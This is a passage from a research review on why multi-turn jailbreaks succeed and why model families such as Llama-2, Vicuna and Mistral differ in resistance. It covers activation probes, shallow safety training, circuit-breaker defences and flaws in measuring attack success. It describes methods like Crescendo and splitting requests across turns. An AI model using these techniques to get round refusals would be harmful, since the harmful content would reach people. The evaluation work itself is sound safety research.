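| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.48 | 7.3% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.41 | 38.7% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 0.36 | 4.6% | 48.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 0.25 | 11.4% | 65.3% |

(For Mistral v0.2, 0.48 is the average of the individual layer values, and the table assumes that the lower success rate belongs to direct requests.)

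The correlation of −0.81 between consistency and jailbreak success comes mostly from the contrast between the three Llama models and the other four, so it supports the view less strongly than its size suggests. Among those four, the Mistral models are more consistent than the Vicuna models but also easier to jailbreak. Llama-3 and Mistral v0.2 differ by only 0.06 in consistency, yet the jailbreaks succeeded on 0.7% of requests with Llama-3 and 68.2% with Mistral v0.2.

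Llama models may also score high on consistency partly because Meta taught them to word refusals uniformly. A model that always refuses in the same stock phrase will produce the same tokens in its middle layers, whether or not its refusals are hard to overcome.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) gives another reason for caution. It tracked a harmfulness direction in several models under single-turn jailbreaks. The jailbreaks weakened the signal along this direction most in Vicuna-13B and much less in MPT-7B, another open-weight model. But the size of the drop did not clearly match how often a jailbreak succeeded. Weakening this signal is probably one of several ways a jailbreak can lead to a harmful answer.

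### What happens to the signal during a conversation

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined the activations of Llama-3-8B during the Crescendo attack, which some of them had helped develop. They also examined a version of the model that another team had retrained with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content.

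Their probe was a small neural network rather than a projection onto a difference of averages. They trained it on the activations of answer tokens from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. On held-out exchanges of the same kind, it classified about 99.7% of the tokens correctly for Llama-3 and 99.9% for the retrained model.

They then carried out five successful Crescendo conversations by hand and applied the probe to the final, harmful answer in each. The answer stayed the same throughout the test, while the amount of conversation in front of it varied. If k is the number of exchanges included, k = 1 means the final question and answer alone, k = 2 adds the exchange before, and so on to the full conversation. (One of the conversations had four exchanges.)

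As k grew, the probe labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. In most conversations, the share fell sharply once a single earlier exchange was included. With the full conversation included, the activations for the same answer were closer to those for harmless answers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a blunt request, the harmful share rose again in every case. This is the same mechanism as in the two-dimensional example, except that they measured it on the answer rather than on the user's message.

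In further tests of what in the conversation causes the shift, pasting the whole exchange into one user message hardly changed the results. This counts against Cheng and colleagues' early impression that models treat their own words as safer than the user's, but fits their finding that pasted conversations also worked. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's questions probably caused most of the shift.

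According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, retraining Llama-3 with circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. In their own automated runs, with up to ten turns and ten chances to take back a refused message, Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the retrained model, compared with 64.2% against the original. A defence trained to react to activations from single harmful exchanges has little to react to if a conversation moves the same content into a different region of activation space.

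The attacks succeeded in all five conversations, so the study cannot show whether the signal stays higher when an attack fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have picked up another difference between single exchanges and conversations, such as style or length, instead of the model's representation of harm.

A later study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), gives some support to that worry. It examined Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, a method in which several cooperating programs plan and carry out the attack. The researchers read the activations at the end of the user's messages and computed directions from differences between average activations. They tested each direction by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher on it than a randomly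 chosen harmless one, which is 50% for a useless direction.

Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, especially under Crescendo and ActorAttack. Directions computed from whole conversations worked better than those computed from single requests. The model therefore seems to carry more information about harm late in an attack, but some of it lies in a direction that a single-turn probe does not capture. Husieva and Alvarez use the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones as a stand-in for refusal, and it was only weakly related to the harmfulness direction.

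The two studies' findings are compatible, because one analyzes the model's internal representation of the answer and the other its representation of the question. But they suggest different accounts of what goes wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that the conversation keeps the model's representations in a region associated with harmless content, so nothing triggers a refusal. Husieva and Alvarez propose that the model does represent the harm, but that this doesn't trigger a refusal. Their evidence is correlational, and late messages in an attack are often more openly harmful than early ones, which would make the late ones easier to classify anyway. A more direct test would be to add the conversation-based harm signal to a model's activations during an attack and check whether refusals return.

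### Safety training that acts on the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7b-chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of those requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

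To see where in an answer the training had its effect, they compared the chat and base models token by token on harmful answers. At each position, let p(v) be the probability that the chat model gives to token v and q(v) the probability that the base model gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, is

D = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

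The divergence is 0 if the models agree. With only two possible tokens, it would be about 1.76 if one model gave them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gave them 10% and 90%. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. When the answer already contained a short harmful opening, the chat models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

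Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to stop partway through a harmful answer.

The idea fits multi-turn attacks well. If the last question seems like a natural next step, the answer is likely to begin helpfully, and little in the model's training would then stop it. Meta's warning that Llama-3.1 has difficulty recovering once it has produced harmful content is consistent with this. But Qi and colleagues tested single requests. Their results also don't help to rank the families, because Llama-2, one of their two examples of shallow training, is the most resistant of the four in most multi-turn tests.

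Later work has qualified the claim but not overturned it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a strong safety signal is still available deep inside a harmful answer. Researchers can detect it by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reading the activation there, and the signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) showed that training in stages can extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under ordinary preference training. Shallow training is therefore a result of common methods and not a fixed limit, though *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a multi-turn defence, still describes it as a known property of current models.

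### No comparison of the families over several turns

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares the internal signals of Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 over several turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues used Llama-3 and a retrained copy of it, and Husieva and Alvarez used Llama-3.1 with two models from other makers. The comparisons that include Vicuna and Mistral cover only single messages. The view is therefore a better explanation of why multi-turn attacks work than of why one family resists them more than another.

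This view is also more compatible with the safety-training view than it first seems, because any difference in how Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat compute refusal must come from the training that followed their shared base model. Zhou, Yu and colleagues support this with their finding that base models recognise harm but don't link it to refusal. The internal account could still show what the training changed and which kinds of training would remain effective in a conversation.

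That pair of models would be the natural place to start. Researchers could give both the same recorded conversations and compute the score s at the final request. Raw scores from two models are on different scales, so they would need to express each one as a position between the model's own averages:

r = (s − s_harmless) / (s_harmful − s_harmless)

In the two-dimensional example, r is 0.92 for the direct request and 0.44 for the same request after the conversation. If r fell much less in Llama-2-chat than in Vicuna, Llama-2-chat's refusal signal would depend more on the subject than Vicuna's does. If r fell equally in both and Llama-2-chat refused anyway, the explanation would be a lower threshold for refusing, which would also fit its refusal of many harmless requests.

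## The view that test settings produce much of the difference

Published multi-turn attack success rates for Llama-2-7B include 28%, 52% and 94.45%. Since results for one model can vary this much, equally large differences between models may not be meaningful. On this view, an attack success rate depends on the whole test setup, including the system prompt, the attacker model, the number of attempts and the judge. A ranking of models based on figures from several papers may therefore mostly reflect differences in the papers' settings.

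### Three success rates for Llama-2-7B

The 28% comes from Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack, the 52% from Cheng and colleagues' fixed script, and the 94.45% from Zhou and Shi's *Multi-Round Jailbreak Attack on Large Language Models* (2024). Zhou and Shi used a language model to split each harmless question in a set into three simpler ones, then trained Llama-3-8B on these examples to split harmful requests the same way. In the attack, the trained model sends its questions to the target one at a time and generates new ones if the target refuses.

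| | Yang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Zhou and Shi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 28% | 52% | 94.45% |
| Checkpoint | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-7b with Meta's chat prompt | "llama2-7B" |
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | The same 50 | AdvBench, number not stated |
| Attacker model | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | WizardLM-70B | Retrained Llama-3-8B |
| Budget | 5 turns, 20 rounds | 3 messages, one try | New questions up to an unstated limit |
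| Longest answer | 300 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Not stated |
| Judge | GPT-3.5-turbo | People | Not stated |

Yang and colleagues' attack had up to 20 rounds to succeed and Cheng and colleagues' script had only one try, yet the script succeeded more often (52% against 28%). The number of attempts therefore can't explain the difference, and the attacker model, the judge or the answer length must have outweighed it. Yang and colleagues limited answers to 300 tokens because they thought very long contexts would make the attack less efficient, but a short limit may cut an answer off before it becomes harmful.

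The 94.45% is much harder to interpret. Zhou and Shi don't say whether they tested the chat model or the base model, or how they decided that an attack had succeeded. Qi and colleagues found that the base model complies with most harmful requests even without an attack, so a high rate on it would mean little. One hint that Zhou and Shi used the chat model is that GCG, their comparison attack, succeeded only 20% of the time. A base model would probably have complied more often than that without any attack.

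Zhou and Shi's figure of 94.45% can't come from a single run through all 520 AdvBench requests, because 491 successes would give 94.42% and 492 would give 94.62%. They also introduce GCG as an attack but later describe it as a safety measure, and treat its low success rate as a sign of good protection. Their figure is too poorly documented to use in a comparison, although a rate above 90% is believable for a persistent attacker, since Nihal and colleagues reached 89.67% on Llama-2-7B by trying five conversation patterns.

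### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when researchers can use attack success rates to compare systems. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for all similar patients. For a single attempt, this probability can be written as

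α = P( s(R, x) = 1 ), with R = L(x′; φ)

Here x is a harmful request drawn from a wider population, x′ is the attack's version of it, and R is the answer. L is the target model and φ its settings, such as the system prompt. The function s is an ideal standard for what counts as harmful. Nobody has access to s, so researchers use a judge instead.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, for example, would not show which drug is better. Second, the measured rates must be accurate estimates of those probabilities. Ideally, a comparison of models changes only the model. The three tests of Llama-2-7B supposedly used the same model but differed in almost everything else.

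### The system prompt

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) used single-turn attacks to measure the effect of system prompts on Llama-2-chat and Vicuna v1.5. For each model, the researchers generated 300 jailbreak prompts with no system prompt, 300 with a short one and 300 with a long one. They then tried each set on the same model under the other two conditions.

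| Model | No system prompt | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 47.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 78.5% | 94.3% | 44.8% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 96.0% | 96.3% | 95.3% |

The long prompt greatly reduced the success rate on both Llama-2 models but had much less effect on Vicuna. At 13B, the success rates on Llama-2 and Vicuna differed by about 50 points with the long prompt and two points with the short one, so the two models would have looked about equally vulnerable in a test that used only the short prompt. Replacing a prompt with a synonymous one of about the same length also changed the results markedly for every model except Vicuna.

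This is some of the best evidence for the view, but each model faced jailbreaks developed against it, and success rates near 100% leave little room for a gap. The columns also use partly different jailbreaks, because each column leaves out the set developed under its own condition.

In a related test of their multi-turn attack, Cheng and colleagues added a defence that wraps the user's messages in a "self-reminder", a text that reminds the model to behave responsibly. The success rate fell from 90% to 66% on Vicuna, and from 52% to 26% on Llama-2, which already had Meta's safety prompt. Vicuna with the reminder and Llama-2 without it each have one safety instruction, and the gap between them is 14 points, compared with 38 when neither has the reminder. With 50 requests, chance could easily produce a gap of 14 points (z of about 1.4). The comparison is rough because the reminder and Meta's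 prompt are different texts, but Vicuna's lack of a safety prompt may account for a good part of its higher score in that test.

Papers also differ on whether Llama-2's "default settings" include its original safety system prompt, since Meta later withdrew it. Cheng and colleagues followed the PAIR and GCG papers in using the prompt, and note that the TAP paper tested Llama-2 without it.

They also gave the Llama-2 prompt to Llama-3-8B, and *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) used it with Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt written for one model may be less effective on another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) altered the weights of several models to stop them refusing. The Llama-2 prompt substantially lowered the success rate of harmful requests on the altered Llama-2 models, while altered Qwen models kept complying. Whether the prompt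 protects Llama-3 as well as Llama-2 is unknown, which makes the small gap between them in Cheng and colleagues' test even harder to interpret.

A safety prompt is optional for Mistral but can make a large difference, as Zheng and colleagues showed in their test of v0.2. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* treats Mistral models as having no separate place for a system prompt, so it puts the safety text in the user's message. In a multi-turn test, researchers would have to decide whether to repeat the safety text in every message or include it only in the first. The same paper gave safety instructions to Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral but not to Vicuna.

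### Chat format and randomness

Each chat model expects its own set of markers around messages, called a chat template. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compared jailbreak success rates with and without the template. Using it lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it on Qwen3-4B, so a formatting mistake doesn't affect every model in the same direction.

A formatting mistake can also affect two models to different degrees. In Zhao and colleagues' test, leaving out the markers after the user's message reduced refusals much more on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. A researcher who made this mistake in a comparison would find Llama-3 far weaker than Llama-2, even though the two refused almost equally often with the correct format.

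Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. Cheng and colleagues turned randomness off, partly because they expected the most probable answer to follow the model's safety training most closely. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied.

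A higher sampling temperature could make no difference in a single-attempt test but a large difference when the attack allows retries, because it can make the same request succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Suppose half of the requests always succeed and the other half never do. The success rate is then 50% after one attempt and still 50% after ten. If every request instead succeeds half the time, the rate is 50% after one attempt but 99.9% after ten independent attempts.

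### The attacker model and the budget

An attacker model can fail for reasons unrelated to the target. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found in preliminary tests that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained an attacker from Llama-3.1-70B and ran it against three commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The trained attacker still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini. Each refusal used up a round without an attack, which made Gemini look slightly more resistant than it was.

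Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, a target that refuses at length, as Llama-2 often does, could weaken the attack as well as resist it. Nobody has tested this on Llama-2. He also found that in conversations of more than about 15 turns, his attacker gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began to copy the target's friendly tone, so extra turns don't always continue the attack.

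In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined budgets and judges more systematically. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework: Crescendo, Yang and colleagues' Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which approaches a subject through related "actors". They ran each attack on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, using Qwen2.5-32B as the attacker model throughout.

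Every conversation had at most five turns. With the large budget, each attack ran much as its inventors had designed it, with up to 50 exchanges with the target, including retries and restarts. The small budget allowed ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also scored the large-budget results in two ways, first with each attack's own judge and then by counting only the successes on which three judges agreed. They applied the stricter rule to the small budget as well. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

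| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-In-The-Door | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| X-Teaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

Foot-In-The-Door drops from first place to fourth between the first column and the last, while Crescendo rises from fourth to first. With the smaller budget, X-Teaming did 31 points worse and Crescendo only three. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did five points better with the smaller budget, probably by chance, which gives some idea of how much the results vary from run to run.

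The models' order changed much less. GPT-5 had the lowest success rate of the four targets for every attack, under both budgets and both scoring rules. Llama-3-70B had a higher rate than Llama-3-8B in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the difference was less than two points in the other four. But the size of the gaps varied greatly. GPT-5's rate was lower than Llama-3-8B's by as little as about three points or as much as 37, depending on the attack and the settings. These results suggest that a success rate can be almost meaningless on its own because it depends so much on the settings, even when the difference between two models remains clear.

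Zhang and colleagues did not test any Llama-2 or Vicuna models, even in a later test of 21 models. That test did include Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral AI. With the same budget and judge, Crescendo succeeded on 87% of requests with Ministral and 58% with Llama-3-8B, while X-Teaming succeeded on 96% and 48%, respectively. Ministral is much newer than Mistral-7B, so these figures can't be used to judge the older model's susceptibility. But a large gap between a Mistral AI model and Llama-3 remained with the settings controlled.

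### Who decides what counts as harmful

In MT-JailBench, the choice of judge changed some results more than the budget did. All three judges were GPT-4o with different written instructions, so the wording alone changed the measured success rates. On Foot-In-The-Door conversations, the judge adapted from Chain of Attack counted less than half as many successes as the judge adapted from Foot-In-The-Door. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some judges inflate the score of the attack they were designed for.

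This casts doubt on high published rates, such as the 98% that Weng and colleagues reported for Foot-In-The-Door on Llama-3-8B. But 25.2% may be too low. Requiring three judges to agree can only lower a success rate, because one overly strict judge is enough to reject a harmful answer.

Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of judge on their own results. The simplest counted an answer as a success if it contained no common refusal phrase. The others were human readers and GPT-4, which scored each answer from 1 to 10.

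| Model | Refusal phrases | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Vicuna | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% | 86% |

Changing the judge moves Llama-2's score by up to ten points, which is more than the gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3 under any one judge. If one paper scored Llama-2 at 60% by checking for refusal phrases and another scored Llama-3 at 58% using GPT-4, comparing their results would put the two models in the wrong order. Even within the table, the order of Vicuna and Mixtral depends on the judge, since Mixtral scores higher than Vicuna with two of the judges and lower with GPT-4.

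Cheng and colleagues explain why searching for refusal phrases is a poor way to judge whether a jailbreak worked. An irrelevant answer counts as a success if it contains none of those phrases. Mixtral sometimes objected to a request and then answered it anyway, which phrase matching can count as a refusal. The errors therefore depend on how each model tends to write. Matching phrases instead of reading the answers added eight points to Llama-2's score and only two to Vicuna's, so using the same judging method for every model can still favour one of them.

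Model judges make large errors too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several automatic judges with the majority verdict of human readers on 596 answers. It reports precision, the share of answers flagged as harmful that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge caught. The two determine how far a measured success rate departs from the true one:

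measured ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. If the true rate were 50%, it would report about 58%. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For the same true rate, the one with the lowest recall would report 3% or 4%, and the one with the highest between 35% and 40%. (Precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful, so the exact numbers would differ in another test.)

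*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds that a judge can become less reliable when the attack, the target model or the type of request changes. Some new attacks may therefore appear to succeed more often only because the judge wrongly counts more of their failures as successes. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because one model's answers may be harder to judge than another's.

Owiredu-Ashley found more agreement among judges in *ADVERSA*. He ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, and the three target models also served as judges. Each scored every answer on a five-point scale, from outright refusal (1) to complete, usable content (5). An attack succeeded if at least two judges gave a score of 4 or 5. Four conversations met this standard, and the judges were unanimous on all four. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was a 1 or a 2, which does not affect the success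 rate.

The three judges may have agreed partly because they were all recent models using the same detailed scale. But according to Owiredu-Ashley, relying on a single judge would have produced the wrong verdict in several other rounds. Four successes are also too few to show how often such judges agree, and none of the targets was a Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 or Llama-3 model.

### Vicuna and Llama-2 under the same settings

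Different settings can explain why two papers disagree about Llama-2-7B, but they can't easily explain why Vicuna does much worse than Llama-2 within the same paper. Yang and colleagues used the same attacker model, judge, budget and answer limit for both, yet on the first set of requests their adaptive attack succeeded more than three times as often with Vicuna. If the true rates were equal, the judge would have had to detect harmful answers from Vicuna more than three times as often as those from Llama-2. Human readers, who are unlikely to make such an error, also found a large gap in Cheng and colleagues' test.

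The system prompt is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't account for the whole gap either. In the single-turn experiment with different prompts, Vicuna-7B was far more vulnerable than Llama-2-7b-chat even when the settings favoured it. Attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time against Vicuna with the long prompt and 47.0% of the time against Llama-2 with no prompt. The evidence is less clear for the 13B models, because the gap nearly disappeared with the short prompt. However, Nihal and colleagues found a gap of almost 28 points between the 13B models under a multi-turn attack.

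Smaller differences are much less reliable, even when they are unlikely to be due to chance, as with the ten-point gap between Llama-3 and Llama-2-7B in Nihal and colleagues' test. A z-score only shows whether the choice of requests could have produced a gap. It doesn't account for a system prompt that suits one model better or a judge that misclassifies one model's answers, and either could produce a gap of that size.

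### What a fair comparison has to report

A paper comparing the four families should report the exact checkpoints, the chat templates, the full system prompt for each model, the temperature and the maximum answer length. No single system prompt is neutral, so it would be best to test every model both without a system prompt and with the same safety prompt.

Researchers should report which model wrote the attacks and how often it refused or lost track of its goal with each target. They should set the same limits on turns, retries, restarts and total messages for every target. They should also state whether each request got one attempt or counted as a success if any of several attempts worked, and how many messages the successful attacks took.

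The paper should include the judge's instructions and a check of its decisions against those of human readers. The check should cover answers from every target model, because a judge that works well on Vicuna's answers may miss harmful ones from Llama-2. If the paper reported the judge's precision and recall for each model, readers could correct the success rates. Publishing the outcome of every attempt at every request would also let them run a paired test and calculate the success rates for fewer attempts.

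## Whether the conversation matters or only the number of attempts

A multi-turn attack sends the target model more messages than a single-turn attack, and each message is another chance to get a harmful answer. Even in a well-controlled test, a high multi-turn success rate may therefore come from the extra attempts alone, or from the earlier messages making the model more likely to accept the last request.

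The four views differ on this question. If test settings produce much of the difference between models, a multi-turn score may be little more than a single-turn score with more attempts allowed. The views based on following a conversation and on the internal refusal signal both require that the context itself helps the attack succeed. The safety-training view is compatible with either answer, because a developer's training can neglect single requests, conversations or both.

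The answer also affects how to interpret a ranking of models. If only the number of attempts matters, Llama-2's lead over Vicuna in multi-turn tests reflects the same resistance that single-turn tests measure. If the conversation also matters, a model could refuse 50 separate messages and still comply after three connected ones.

### What repeated attempts could achieve alone

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Three attempts at 20% each therefore succeed at least once 48.8% of the time. The figure is lower when some requests are harder than others. For example, if half of the requests succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, the average for one attempt is still 20%, but three attempts succeed at least once only 39.2% of the time. No mix of easy and hard requests with the same average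 can exceed 48.8%, so the formula gives an upper limit for pure repetition, as long as later attempts are no better than the first. If a multi-turn attack clearly exceeds that limit, its later messages must have had some advantage that the first one lacked.

In practice, repeating an attack can raise its success rate much less than independent runs would, because an attack that fails on a request once is likely to fail on it again. Novikova and colleagues tested GOAT, an automated multi-turn attack, on HarmBench requests. With the larger attacker model, GOAT succeeded against Llama-3-70B on 6.7% of requests after one run and 13.3% after five, while independent runs would have reached about 29%. With the same attacker model, Crescendo's success rate against Llama-3-8B was 2.2% after one run and did not increase after five.

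Novikova and colleagues' own attack makes better use of failed messages. When a message makes no progress, the software deletes that exchange from the target's conversation, but the attacker model keeps a note of the message and why it failed. On Llama-3-70B, one run of at most 20 messages succeeded on 17.8% or 18.9% of HarmBench requests, depending on the attacker model. Five runs of any older attack they tested did no better. They attribute most of the gain to the notes on failed messages.

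A third possible cause is that the attacker learns from refusals. It can do this even when the target receives each attempt as a separate prompt with no history, as in PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. Such learning may explain part of the gain that Yang and colleagues measured from feedback.

### Opening questions compared with extra attempts

Cheng and colleagues tried 15 difficult requests twice each on Llama-2-13b, and their results can be compared directly with the ceiling. In the last column, every message counts as a separate attempt with a 20% chance of success, the rate they measured for a rephrased request without any opening questions.

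| Opening questions | Messages in total | Measured ASR | Ceiling for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.6% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 90.0% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 83.3% | 67.2% |

This favors repetition as the explanation, because only the last message asks for the harmful answer. Even so, it would take about ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, to match the result with two opening questions.

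However, the 20% is a rough figure. It comes from three requests out of 15, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%. At 45%, at least one of three attempts would succeed 83% of the time, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues measured. They also picked requests on which simple attacks fail, which lowers the starting rate and makes any gain look larger.

The 87.6% is also odd because it matches no whole number of successes out of 15 or 30 (26 out of 30 would be 86.7%). It is well above the 52% that the same attack achieved on ordinary AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B, although one would expect a lower rate on requests chosen for their difficulty. The larger model or different settings may explain the gap, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

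The control with unrelated questions is more convincing. It also used three messages, so extra attempts can't explain the gap between its 13.3% and the 87.6%. The gap is also far too large to be chance, even with only 15 requests. At least on this model, the content of the earlier conversation made a difference.

### The same content in one message or several

An attacker can supply the context of a whole conversation in one message, without multiple turns. Cheng and colleagues tried several arrangements of the same two opening questions and final request. Sending each question separately gave the usual success rate of 87.6%. The rate fell to 73.3% when both opening questions were in one message and the request was in the next, and to 40% when all three were in a single message.

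Pasting in the model's answers as well brought the single message back to about 87.6%. In *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues rewrote multi-turn jailbreaks designed by people as single prompts, formatted as lists or program code, and found that they kept their effect. Neither result supports the idea that only the number of attempts matters, because the single message still contains material from the whole conversation. Both suggest that a "multi-turn weakness" may often be a weakness to a certain kind of context, which single-turn tests with longer prompts could also detect.

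*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) provides a more controlled comparison. Its attack replaces the sensitive words in a request with harmless ones and gives the target model a key for decoding them. The single-turn version sends the key and the request together, while the multi-turn version sends the same text in pieces over several turns. Gibbs and colleagues tested 382 cases in both forms on eight models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and labelled the answers by hand.

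Spreading a request over several messages did little by itself. The attack succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% in several, a difference well within chance for a test of this size (z of about 1).

Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on the cases where only one form worked. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split across turns and 8.3% only as a single message. But these percentages are consistent with a total of 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only when split and one only as a single message. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Each prompt was also run only once in each form, and even two runs of the same form would sometimes give different results. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation may have affected the size of the effect.

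Splitting the text also made the task harder to follow. Llama-3-8B understood 67.4% of the single messages but only 47.8% of the split versions. Among the attacks that the models understood, the average success rate was 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones, so confusion may have hidden part of a real effect. The early messages contain only the decoding key and don't gradually approach the subject, so the test provides little evidence about attacks like Crescendo.

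*MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims and one attempt each, and found that the multi-turn attacks succeeded more often. Extra attempts therefore can't explain the difference. But a separate tool wrote the single-turn prompts, so the difference could be due to better writing in the multi-turn prompts as much as to the conversation.

### How much of a conversation an attack needs

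Another approach is to delete the beginning of an attack that worked. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) did this with conversations of up to five turns from two attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail. They sent only the attacker's last few messages, word for word, in a new conversation and let the target write new replies.

Let v be the score that the original attack reached at turn j, and v(k) the score when only the last k messages remain. The effective horizon H is the smallest k for which

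v(k) ≥ v − ε

where ε is a small allowance for a lower score. Dividing H by j gives the share of the messages that the attack needed. For a five-turn attack, this share would be 0.2 if the last message always worked alone and 1 if the attack always needed the whole conversation. Over 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average was 0.51, or between two and three messages.

These results fall between the two explanations. If later messages were only fresh attempts, the last one should usually have worked without the others. In two-turn attacks, the averages of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail mean that the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. Longer attacks usually needed some of the earlier conversation, but not all of it.

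The method probably underestimates how much of the conversation is necessary, because each length that Wei and colleagues tried gave the attack another chance to succeed, and they recorded the shortest one that worked. A deleted message may also have helped the attacker earlier, since the target's reply could have shown what to ask next, even though the message was no longer needed as context.

They also continued failed attacks for five more turns. X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3.3-70B was 80.5% after the first five turns. It rose to 90.6% when the attack continued from the full conversation, and to 95.6% when it went back to the most promising point and kept only the messages needed to reach it. The success rate of another attack, ActorBreaker, rose from 32.7% to 54.7% with the full conversation and to 60.4% with the shortened one.

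The shortened version did best with both attacks on all six models tested. Finding the right place to cut takes some extra messages, which may give this version a small advantage. Still, the results suggest that the history of a failed attack can hinder later attempts. This would also explain why deleting rejected exchanges helps Novikova and colleagues' attack. Context can make a harmful answer more or less likely, so counting turns alone hides two opposite effects.

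### Whether weak models fail at the first message

A poorly defended model might give a harmful answer to the first message. Its multi-turn attack success rate would then measure the same weakness as its single-turn rate. Only models that resist single messages could show a separate multi-turn weakness.

Cheng and colleagues' main test fits this idea, because their three-message script did no better than PAIR on Vicuna but far better on Llama-2. PAIR sends the target many more messages than the script, so the number of attempts can't explain the script's better result on Llama-2. The two attacks word their messages very differently, though, which may explain part of the gap.

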